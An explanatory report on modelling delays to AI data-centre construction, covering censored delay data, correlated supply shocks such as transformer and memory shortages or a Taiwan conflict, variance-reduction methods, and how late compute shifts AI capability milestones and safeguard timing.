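Suppose a modeller has collected the original opening dates of eight projects, all of which missed them. Four opened 1, 2, 4 and 7 months late. The other four are still under construction and are already 3, 5, 9 and 12 months late.

The median delay among finished projects is three months. This is too low because it excludes unfinished projects, even if they are already a year late. Counting unfinished projects at their current delay raises the median to 4.5 months, which is also too low because those projects will be delayed further.

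Statisticians call the unfinished projects censored, meaning that their final delay is known only to exceed some value. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, uses each project for as long as someone has observed it. Every time a project opens, the method multiplies the share still unopened by the fraction of observed projects that did not open at that point:

*S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all opening times up to t*

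Here *dᵢ* is the number of projects that open at a given delay, and *nᵢ* is the number still under observation just before.

| Months late | What happens | Projects under observation just before | Share not yet open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one opens | 8 | 87.5% |
| 2 | one opens | 7 | 75% |
| 3 | one is unfinished, data end | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | one opens | 5 | 60% |
| 5 | one is unfinished, data end | 4 | 60% |
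| 7 | one opens | 3 | 40% |
| 9 and 12 | two are unfinished, data end | 2, then 1 | 40% |

The share falls below half at seven months, so the P50 is seven months, more than twice the figure from finished projects alone. The curve never falls to 20%, so these data do not give a P80.

A simulation needs the whole distribution, so the modeller has to assume a shape for the rest. With an exponential distribution, the best estimate of the mean is the total lateness observed so far divided by the number of openings:

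*43 months / 4 = 10.75 months*

This gives a P50 of 7.5 months, close to the Kaplan–Meier result, and a P80 of 17.3 months. But with only four openings, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly 5 to 39 months. A modeller can include this uncertainty in the simulation by drawing the mean at random in each run.

Cancelled projects should be counted separately from censored ones. If the project that was five months late has been abandoned, calling it censored would imply that it could still open. Counting it as cancelled gives 55% of projects open after seven months, 15% cancelled and 30% undecided, whereas the Kaplan–Meier table would have put 60% open. The final share of cancellations could be between 15% and 45%, depending on how many of the undecided projects are cancelled.

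Sightline counted nine cancellations among 777 projects, about 1%, yet Zou and Taylor expect that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. Both could be right, because most of the 777 projects haven't reached their opening dates and developers seldom announce that they have abandoned a project.

In each run, the program can first draw whether a site is cancelled, then draw a delay only if it isn't. The chance of cancellation should depend on how far along the site is. The Federal Reserve economists found that developers abandoned a third of projects before construction, and a site with a finished roof is surely much less likely to be cancelled. SemiAnalysis' test of land, power and permits would be a reasonable way to sort the sites in between, although the firm doesn't publish a cancellation rate for each group.

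All of this assumes that unfinished projects will open at the rate that finished ones did. Wang doubts this. She told Latitude Media that developers planned the 2025 projects before today's shortages and that projects due in 2026 would probably face "even steeper challenges". SynMax's shorter build times suggest the opposite. A modeller can fit each year's projects separately to see which effect is stronger, but the 2026 group will have few completed delays until well into 2027.

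## Shocks that delay many sites at once, and how to estimate rare outcomes

After fitting a delay distribution to past sites, a modeller can most easily simulate ten sites by drawing each one's delay independently. Early and late sites then partly cancel out, so the forecast for the group looks much more certain than the forecast for any one site. Most of that added certainty is false if a single shortage can delay all ten.

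### Do the delays average out?

Suppose each site's delay has a standard deviation σ of 3.5 months, as in the three-input example, and any two delays have a correlation of ρ (the letter that stood for utilisation in the queueing formulas). The average delay of *n* sites then has a variance of

*σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)*

For ten independent sites, the standard deviation of the average is 1.1 months. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 2.6 months.

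A modeller could test this by measuring how much the average delay of ten sites varies from one year's projects to the next, but five yearly averages give only a rough estimate. If their standard deviation were 2.6 months, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1. Because the trackers have only a few years of detailed records, it is more useful to ask what the sites have in common.

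A shared cause of delay is especially bad for a developer who is relying on a backup site. In the three-input example, a site has a 5.4% chance of starting fit-out more than 12 months late. Suppose a training run could use either of two such sites. The chance that both are that late is 0.3% if their delays are independent, but close to 5.4% if the same shortage delays both.

Within a single site, correlation has the opposite effect. If the building, power and chips were always late by the same amount, fit-out would start three months late on average instead of 5.5, because there would be no merge effect.

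### Transformers and switchgear

Every large data centre needs transformers and switchgear, which connects and protects electrical circuits. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a 2025 survey in which power transformers took 128 weeks to arrive and the larger units used at power stations took 144. It also reports that only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that utilities and data-centre developers compete for the same factory slots. When a factory falls behind, it therefore delays many customers at once.

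E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* gives a wait of 18 to 36 months for electrical equipment in general, while Zhou, relaying a Bloomberg report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, gives up to five years for transformers. Moving abroad may not help much. In Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom*, six manufacturers report supply problems in India, and one expects to struggle to meet demand by 2027 or 2028.

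Builders can plan around a long lead time. But if lead times grow after builders have set their dates, delays are correlated across sites, because everyone who planned with the old lead time is late by a similar amount.

On-site power may depend on the same factories, so it may not avoid this problem. The research organisation RAND examined this in *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) and a later brief, *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. Its researchers listed 220 components and scored how vulnerable their supply was, using measures such as supplier concentration and trade volatility. Generating equipment, including gas turbines, generally scored as more vulnerable than transmission equipment. Off-grid projects also need many of the same parts as grid-connected ones.

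This weakens the earlier result that a two-month workaround cuts the chance of a delay of more than 12 months from 5.4% to 0.3%. If there is a 20% chance that a shortage makes the workaround unavailable too, the figure is at least

*0.2 × 5.4% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 1.3%*

It would be higher still if the shortage also made the original inputs later.

RAND estimates that disruptions to grid-connected generating equipment could reduce available net generating capacity by 7% to 31% by 2030, compared with a case without additional delays. Disruptions to batteries could reduce on-site capacity by about 8%. These scenarios illustrate how bad a disruption could be, but a modeller still has to estimate how likely each one is.

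Trade policy could cause such a disruption. Zhou reports that American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, and that China supplies over 40% of American battery imports. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the power grid. If the declaration leads to import restrictions, sites across the country could lose their deliveries in the same week.

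### Memory, labour and export controls

The memory shortage affects even more sites because AI servers everywhere need memory chips from the same few companies. Each server needs high-bandwidth memory beside its processors and ordinary memory elsewhere, and a shortage of either can delay the whole system. HardverFokusz.hu's *Dell* (2026) reports that memory supply directly limits how fast Dell can deliver its $95 billion backlog of AI servers.

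Suppliers disagree about when the memory shortage will end. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). SK Hynix, one of the largest memory producers, expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). A supplier negotiating long-term contracts has some reason to emphasise scarcity, but new factories take years to build, and one of SK Hynix's won't start production until 2030.

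If everyone expects a shortage, planned dates should already allow for it, but many sites are delayed together if it lasts longer than expected. A simulation can therefore draw one end date for the shortage in each run, for example between late 2028 and 2030, and use it for every site. Drawing a separate end date for each site would wrongly make the errors average out.

Buyers with supply contracts may get their memory on time while others wait much longer. Micron has already allocated about 75% of its 2027 memory output, according to Playtech's *Criza memoriilor RAM se prelungește până în 2028*, and SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. When supply is fixed, extra chips for one buyer leave fewer for the others, so delays can even be negatively correlated. The national total may then be fairly predictable even though nobody outside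 the contracts knows which developer will be late.

There is less evidence on labour. ProLift cites an estimate by Allianz Research that the construction industry lacks about 439,000 skilled workers. This national figure doesn't show which sites will wait for electricians. Crews can travel, but probably not enough to make the whole country one labour market. A reasonable model would therefore give each region its own shortage and correlate the delays within it.

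Export controls can delay one group of buyers and help another. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. This affected all Chinese buyers at once, while buyers elsewhere could gain from any manufacturing capacity it freed. A simulation of worldwide compute should move chips between countries when controls change, whereas a simulation of Chinese developers alone can treat the change as a delay they all share.

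### A war over Taiwan

The largest shock that could delay many sites at once is a conflict that stops chip production in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates from 2024 data that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75% in its scenario of a war between the United States and China, and by 60% in its blockade scenario.

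A war would also reduce the supply of the other inputs. In the scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, which would cut off Chinese transformers and batteries, and fighting disrupts ports in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory. If a simulation drew delays for chips, memory and electrical equipment independently, it would almost never produce shortages of all three at once.

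*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes most AI forecasts for considering a conflict only if AI causes it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers invading Taiwan because the United States has more compute. The essay argues that China may act for reasons unrelated to AI, such as its leader's wish to secure his legacy or a belief that it should act before slower growth and a demographic crisis weaken it relative to the United States. It accepts that a model can leave out wars, but says forecasters should state this clearly and estimate how likely a war is.

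This argument is stronger for forecasts that look further ahead. If the yearly chance of a stoppage were 4%, the chance of at least one after the end of 2026 would be 6% by mid-2028, 13% by mid-2030 and 28% by the end of 2034. The essay was a response to forecasts that had moved into the 2030s, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. Ignoring Taiwan makes little difference to a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2028, but a war is one of the larger risks to a forecast of 2034.

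The 4% is an assumption, and published odds don't narrow it down much. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 30% chance of an invasion before 2030 and 41% before 2035, or about 5% a year. They also gave a 20% chance of one before 2028, which had fallen to 15% by October 2025. On a separate Metaculus question, only 86 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030, or about 11% a year.

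The consensus forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* was much lower in late 2025, at 1% for the following six months, or about 2% a year. This was despite the question covering blockades and attacks as well as invasions. Some of the gap may be because forecasters expect the danger to grow later.

More recent reporting supports that view. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that US officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because China's military preparations were delayed. They thought China might consider force after Taiwan's 2028 election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again. A modeller could reflect this with a 1% chance in 2027 and 5% in each of the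 next four years. The five-year total would be 19%, close to the 18% from a constant 4%, but only 1 percentage point of it would fall before 2028.

The length of a stoppage is just as uncertain. The LessWrong essay cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another discussion's forecast that microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

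### Adding one stoppage to the simulation

Suppose a site should start fit-out in five years and has the ordinary delays of the three-input example. Each year there is a 4% chance of a stoppage, which can happen only once and delays the site by another 20 months. The chance that it happens within the five years is

*1 − 0.96⁵ = 18%*

This adds 3.7 months to the average delay (0.18 × 20, using unrounded values). The table shows how the result changes with the yearly chance. The 2% and 11% rows roughly match the RAND forecast and the Metaculus blockade forecast.

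| Yearly chance of a stoppage | Chance over five years | Mean delay | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.5 months | 4.7 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| 2% | 10% | 7.4 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 19.6 |
| 4% | 18% | 9.2 | 5.7 | 15.2 | 24.5 |
| 11% | 44% | 14.3 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 27.5 |

At 4%, the P50 moves by only one month, but the P80 almost doubles. About four runs in five have no extra delay, and the rest have 20 months. A planner who added the average of 3.7 months to every date would be wrong in both cases.

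The stoppage also makes delays at different sites correlated. If the delays at ten sites are otherwise independent, a 4% yearly chance of a stoppage gives any two of them a correlation of 0.83. Drawing the stoppage once per run and applying it to every site that needs new chips models this shared delay correctly. Drawing the delays from a bell curve with the same correlation would be a mistake, because most runs would then contain a moderate shared delay, which can't happen.

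The 20-month figure is still crude. A site whose chips had already arrived might not be delayed, and developers would compete for whatever chips factories outside Taiwan could still make. The average also depends heavily on the worst cases. If one stoppage in ten lasted 15 years, the addition to the mean would rise from 3.7 to 6.6 months, although the P50 and P80 would not change.

### When very long delays are more common

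Ordinary delays can have longer tails than the exponential distribution allows. Exponential delays are memoryless, meaning that the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the delay has already lasted, but a transformer that is a year late may have a more serious problem than one that is a week late.

The Lomax distribution represents this. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 3 months, it has the same mean as before, three months, but the chance that an input is more than *t* months late is

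*(1 + t/3)^(−2)*

With these settings, the expected further delay grows with the delay so far. An input that is six months late will take another nine months on average, instead of three. The same distribution arises if each input's delay is exponential but some inputs are much harder to get than others, with delivery rates that follow a gamma distribution.

For one input, the chance of more than 24 months is 1/81, or 1.2%. For the latest of three independent inputs it is

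*1 − (1 − 1/81)³ = 3.7%*

compared with 0.10% in the original example.

| Latest of three inputs | Exponential delays | Lomax delays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 months | 6.6 months |
| P50 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| P80 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| P90 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Chance of more than 12 months | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| Chance of more than 24 months | 0.10% | 3.7% |

The P80s are almost the same, so a modeller who checked only that figure would not notice the difference. Historical records may not show it either. Even if delays follow the Lomax distribution, there is a 29% chance that none of 100 recorded deliveries was more than 24 months late.

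A Lomax distribution with a shape of 2 has infinite variance. The usual formula for the error of a simulated mean doesn't apply, because one enormous delay can shift the average of thousands of runs, but percentiles remain stable. Real projects aren't delayed indefinitely, so a modeller can also set a maximum delay beyond which the developer cancels the project.

### More precision from the same number of runs

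The standard error of a simulated mean is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. This hardly matters for a simulation with three inputs, but variance reduction is useful when a program follows hundreds of sites and queues and may be slow, or when a planner wants to compare dozens of plans.

**Common random numbers** help when comparing two plans. The program uses the same random draws for both, so plan B doesn't look better merely because it got luckier weather. If A and B are the delays under the two plans,

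*Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)*

If two quantities each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 therefore makes this variance a tenth of what it would be with independent draws.

For instance, guaranteeing on-time chips at the three-input site saves one month on average. The estimated saving has a variance of 23.5 per pair of runs with independent draws and 5 with common draws, so common draws need about a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The method fails if the two plans stop using the same draws for the same inputs. If plan B needs one extra random number for a workaround, every later draw may go to the wrong input. Giving each input at each site its own stream of random numbers prevents this.

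**Antithetic variates** pair each run with an opposite one. A program can turn a random number U between 0 and 1 into an exponential delay by calculating −3 ln U. The paired run uses 1 − U, so a long delay in one run comes with a short delay in the other. The average of two results with correlation ρ has a variance of

*σ² × (1 + ρ)/2*

For a single exponential delay, ρ is 1 − π²/6, or −0.645, which leaves 35% of the variance that two independent runs would have. The method works when later inputs always make the result later. This condition can fail with shared crews, because a delay at site A can let site B open earlier. If very high and very low draws produce similar results, the pair has a positive correlation and the method does worse than independent runs. It also does almost nothing to improve the estimate for the 0.10% event, because neither run in a typical pair contains it.

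**Control variates** use a quantity whose true average the modeller already knows. At the three-input site, the three delays add up to nine months on average. If they add up to 9.3 in a particular set of runs, the set contains too many late inputs, and the modeller can correct for it:

*corrected result = Y − b × (C − E[C]), with b = Cov(Y, C)/Var(C)*

Here Y is the delay to fit-out and C is the sum of the three delays. The factor *b* is 0.61, so the modeller subtracts 0.18 months from the simulated average. The correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and C. That correlation is 0.91, which leaves 18% of the variance. A weak control is hardly worth using, since a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance. An incorrect value for the known average of C is worse, because it shifts every result.

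**Stratified sampling** fixes how many runs fall into each category. With a 4% yearly chance of a stoppage, a modeller using 10,000 runs can include exactly 1,846 with a stoppage instead of leaving the number to chance. If category *k* has probability *w*, variance σ² and *n* runs, the estimated mean has a variance of

*sum over categories of w² × σ²/n*

In the stoppage example, the variance per run falls from 72.5 to 12.25, almost a sixfold reduction. The modeller can also put half the runs in the stoppage category to study it more closely, as long as that category still has a weight of 18% in the final average. However, the number of categories grows quickly with the number of inputs, and splitting ten inputs into five ranges each makes almost ten million combinations.

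**Latin hypercube sampling** avoids this by stratifying every input separately. With 1,000 runs, the program divides each input's distribution into 1,000 equally likely slices, draws once from each slice, and randomly matches the draws across inputs. This removes nearly all the variance from the inputs' separate effects. It leaves about 9% of the original variance for the average delay at the three-input site with many runs.

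The method helps much less in estimating outcomes that need several inputs to be very late together. The random pairing makes inputs independent unless the modeller includes their common cause as a separate input. The runs are no longer independent, so the usual standard error is wrong. Repeating the whole procedure several times and measuring how much the averages vary gives a better estimate of the error.

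**Conditional Monte Carlo** replaces part of the simulation with an exact calculation. If Y is the result and Z is the part the program still draws at random,

*Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])*

Calculating the average of Y for each Z removes the first term. To estimate the chance that a site is more than 24 months late, the program can draw only the building and power delays and call the longer one M. The chance that the chips arrive last and more than 24 months late is then *e^(−max(24, M)/3)*. Each input is equally likely to be the latest, so multiplying by three gives the estimate for the site. M is almost never more than 24 months, so nearly every run gives 0.10% and a handful of runs would be enough.

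This works so well because the example is simple. When several sites wait for the same crew, the modeller may no longer know the exact probability of the last step.

### Making rare delays happen more often

Importance sampling can handle more complicated programs. It deliberately draws long delays too often and then gives those runs less weight.

Ordinary sampling shows why this is useful. If an event has probability *p*, the squared relative error of its estimated probability after *n* runs is (1 − *p*)/(*np*). For a relative error of 10%, the square has to be 0.01, so

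*n = 100 × (1 − p)/p*

The exact probability of more than 24 months in the three-input example is 0.1006%, which requires about 99,300 runs.

Now suppose the program draws each delay from an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months instead of three. About 35% of runs then exceed 24 months. To correct for this, it weights each run by how likely its delays are under the original distribution compared with the new one. For delays *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*, the weight is

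*w = 64 × e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4)*

The estimate is the total weight of the late runs divided by the total number of runs. Its average is exactly *p*, and the variance of the weights determines how many runs are needed.

To find this variance, we need the average of *w*² over all runs, counting runs that aren't late as zero. For one input, the squared weight times the new probability density is

*(4/3) × e^(−7x/12)*

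The area under this curve is 16/7 over all delays and (16/7)(1 − e^(−14)) over delays of up to 24 months. A run is late unless all three delays are within 24 months, so the average squared weight is

*M₂ = (16/7)³ × [1 − (1 − e^(−14))³] = 0.0000298*

The same 10% relative error then takes

*n = 100 × (M₂/p² − 1) = about 2,840 runs*

or one thirty-fifth as many as ordinary sampling.

A poorly chosen distribution can be less efficient than ordinary sampling. With a mean of 100 months, almost every run is late, but the weights vary so much that the estimate takes about 205,000 runs, twice as many. Stretching irrelevant inputs is even worse. If the program also used the 12-month mean for 27 inputs at nine other sites and included them in the weights, the average squared weight would be about five billion times as large. The modeller should therefore stretch only the delays that can cause the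 event.

The new distribution also needs a long enough tail. If the true delays followed a Lomax distribution, drawing them from an exponential distribution with any mean would give the estimate infinite variance. A few enormous delays would have huge weights, but a typical set of runs would miss them, making the estimate look more precise than it was.

All these methods reduce only sampling error, the difference between the result of a finite set of runs and the model's exact result. They can't correct a wrong distribution or add a common cause of delay that the model omits. With exponential delays and no stoppage, importance sampling gives a 0.10% chance of more than 24 months, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. If the delays actually follow a Lomax distribution, the chance is 3.7%. If they are exponential but there is also a 4% yearly chance of a 20-month stoppage,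 it is 11%.

With 10,000 ordinary runs, the standard error would be only about a third of the 0.10%. But uncertainty about the tail and the stoppage changes the answer more than a hundredfold, so a modeller worried about rare delays should work on those two first.

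## How far late compute postpones a safety-relevant milestone

A simulation of chips, sites and shared shocks produces the dates when sites are energised. To estimate from these when a dangerous capability will arrive, the modeller also needs a rule for how much a compute shortage slows AI progress. Late hardware can postpone a milestone by weeks or years, depending on how much of the compute is late and whether software keeps improving in the meantime.

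### Late, missing or slower-growing compute

The simplest milestone depends only on compute, so a company reaches it when its total compute passes a certain level. Suppose the total grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate Edelman and Ho estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

If every chip, building and power line is six months late, the company reaches the milestone six months late. Progress from any other source would shorten the delay.

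If only one campus is late, the company's other sites keep growing. Suppose the campus would have held 20% of the company's compute on the planned date. The other sites provide 80% on that day, and at 2.2-fold growth they make up the rest in

*ln(1/0.8) / ln(2.2) = 0.28 years*

or 3.4 months. The milestone slips by 3.4 months whether the campus opens a year late or never opens at all. With fourfold growth, it would slip by only 1.9 months. The exception is a training run that fits on no other site. That run has to wait as long as the campus does, unless the developer can split it between sites.

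If growth itself slows, the delay depends on how far away the milestone is. Halving the exponential growth rate, from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.5-fold, doubles the remaining wait, so a milestone one year away slips by one year and a milestone four years away slips by four. Forecasters therefore need to know whether late projects are shifting the growth curve or flattening it, which they can't learn from counting late sites.

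### Why time horizons might grow only as fast as compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon. They start from two relationships:

*H = F(S × C)*

*dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here H is the time horizon, C is training compute and S is software efficiency. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ measures the benefit of extra experiments. As in the AI Futures Model, β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

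Dividing the second relationship by S shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/S^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles down. If software falls behind, the ratio rises and software speeds up, and if software gets ahead, the ratio falls and software slows down. The ratio is stable only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so

*growth of S = (λ/β) × growth of E*

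Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when S × C rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the company's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

*growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g*

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant over that period, though in principle it could change as models improve. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth would then slow the doubling of time horizons from every seven months to every 14.

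Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models within each family share the same software but differ in size and training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks (the shared-slope R²).

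The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which wasn't ideal for the largest. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. But the fit uses only 30 data points, most of them time horizons that the researchers inferred from other benchmarks. It also tests only γ, not the more doubtful assumption that experimental compute alone drives software progress. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

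### From 2029 to 2033, and perhaps back again

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, AI reaches one-month tasks seven years later than it would if the old trend continued. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is further behind, so more of its remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown.

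The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative. The delays would be longer if γ falls as models grow, which the points below the line might indicate. With a curve fitted to those points, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

Time horizons have grown faster since then, doubling in about four months instead of the seven the forecast assumed. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of just under five hours was 5.1 doublings short of a working month (about 167 hours). Closing that gap would take 36 months from the end of 2025 at the old pace. At the new pace it would take 20, so the milestone would arrive around August 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection could affect it. The slowdown could still delay milestones that require longer tasks or higher reliability.

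The faster pace also casts doubt on the model. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown only about fourfold a year. If both numbers are right, something other than the amount of compute has sped up progress.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown as well. The 2025 projection came from a news report with $350 billion in its headline. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. These totals may not cover the same costs or years. If the increase from $350 billion to $856 billion means that OpenAI will have 2.4 times as much research compute in 2030 as it projected in 2025, time horizons would also be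 about 2.4 times as long, a gain of 1.3 doublings. That equals nine months of progress when time horizons double every seven months, and more after growth has slowed.

OpenAI may not be able to spend that much. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company is on track to run out by 2028 of the $122 billion it raised in March. 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that a Bernstein analyst counts $614 billion of spending by 2030 in OpenAI's disclosed contracts, and that construction delays could reduce or postpone this spending.

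Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute keeps growing after 2030 at the rate OpenAI projected for 2029–2030, so even with a new total, their dates in the 2030s would depend heavily on one year of the company's forecast.

### Can software make up for late chips?

The opposing view is that software keeps improving while the hardware is late. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. If it does so whatever happens to the hardware, and compute grows 2.2-fold, effective compute grows 6.6-fold a year. A hardware delay then affects less than half of this growth (on a logarithmic scale), and a company whose compute is six months late falls behind by only

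*6 × ln(2.2) / ln(6.6) = 2.5 months*

The table compares this with software that advances only as fast as compute allows, for a milestone that was originally four years away.

| What happens to compute | Delay if software depends on compute | Delay if software triples every year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is six months late | up to 6 months | 2.5 months |
| A campus with 20% of compute is missing | 3.4 months | 1.4 months |
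| Growth halves | 48 months | 13 months |

Whitfill and colleagues assume the case in the middle column. In their model, experimental compute is the only input to software progress, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. They state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more chips. Because this is an assumption, their delays aren't evidence that no singularity will happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges the opposite gap in its 2026 text: it models self-reinforcing AI research but not the conditions under which a shortage of training or experimental compute could stop it.

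Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient, and this adds 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least

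*1 / 0.065 = about 15%*

Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over the 16 points that Claude gained between early 2025 and version 4.8, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole gain came from the last nine or ten points, the recent figure would be close to 15%.

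AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with late hardware would have fewer of these AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. However, extra AI labour may not help much for long. In a METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns fell more slowly.

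### Do experiments need more compute?

The best attempt to directly measure how easily research labour can replace compute produced two opposite results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. More research labour can largely make up for missing chips if the elasticity is above 1, but can't help at all if it is zero.

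Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a company that lost half its research compute could keep up its research effort with 62% more labour, if compute and labour started out equally important. But when they assumed that useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests instead that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

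Evidence from past improvements supports a close link between software progress and compute. Earlier research estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales, especially the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

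If much of what looks like software progress actually comes from scale, slower growth in compute will slow software progress too. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so applying the results to leading models means extrapolating very far.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) comes closer to the opposing view. It estimates how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Limits of a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025 might slow it. For comparison, a six-month delay leaves a company whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year with only about a third less compute than planned.

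These findings are compatible, since researchers might discover a technique on a small cluster but get its full benefit only in a large training run. Late chips would then delay the benefits more than the discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have favoured techniques that need scale because they expected more compute every year. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for techniques that work well on fewer chips.

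### Why the next model may be a bigger jump

Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months. With effective compute growing 6.6-fold a year, each model uses about 2.6 times as much as the one before. If the power connection for the next run is six months late, the developer has to skip a model. Meanwhile, chips keep arriving at the warehouse and researchers keep improving the software on older clusters, so the next model the developer trains uses 6.6 times as much effective compute as the last one it trained.

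If the chips themselves are late, there is no stockpile, but the software is still a year better, so the next model uses about 4.4 times as much effective compute as the previous one. The increase would be the normal factor of 2.6 only if software progress had also stalled for six months.

A hardware delay can therefore give safety researchers more time but fewer intermediate models to study. They would have to prepare for a 6.6-fold step in effective compute without seeing how their safeguards worked on a model halfway. To capture this, a simulation should record both the date of the next model and how much effective compute it uses compared with the last one.

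### Will the safeguard be ready first?

A delay reduces risk more reliably if it allows a safeguard to be ready before the capability it is meant for. Suppose the safeguard takes an average of 20 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and the capability takes an average of 24 months, with a standard deviation of 9 months, and that the two times are independent and normally distributed.

A simulation could draw both dates in each run, but this example also has an exact answer. The gap between the dates averages four months, and its standard deviation is √(6² + 9²), or 10.8 months. The chance that the safeguard comes first is therefore

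*Φ(4 / 10.8) = 64%*

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The table shows how delays change this. Its last column averages over all runs, counting zero months whenever the safeguard comes first.

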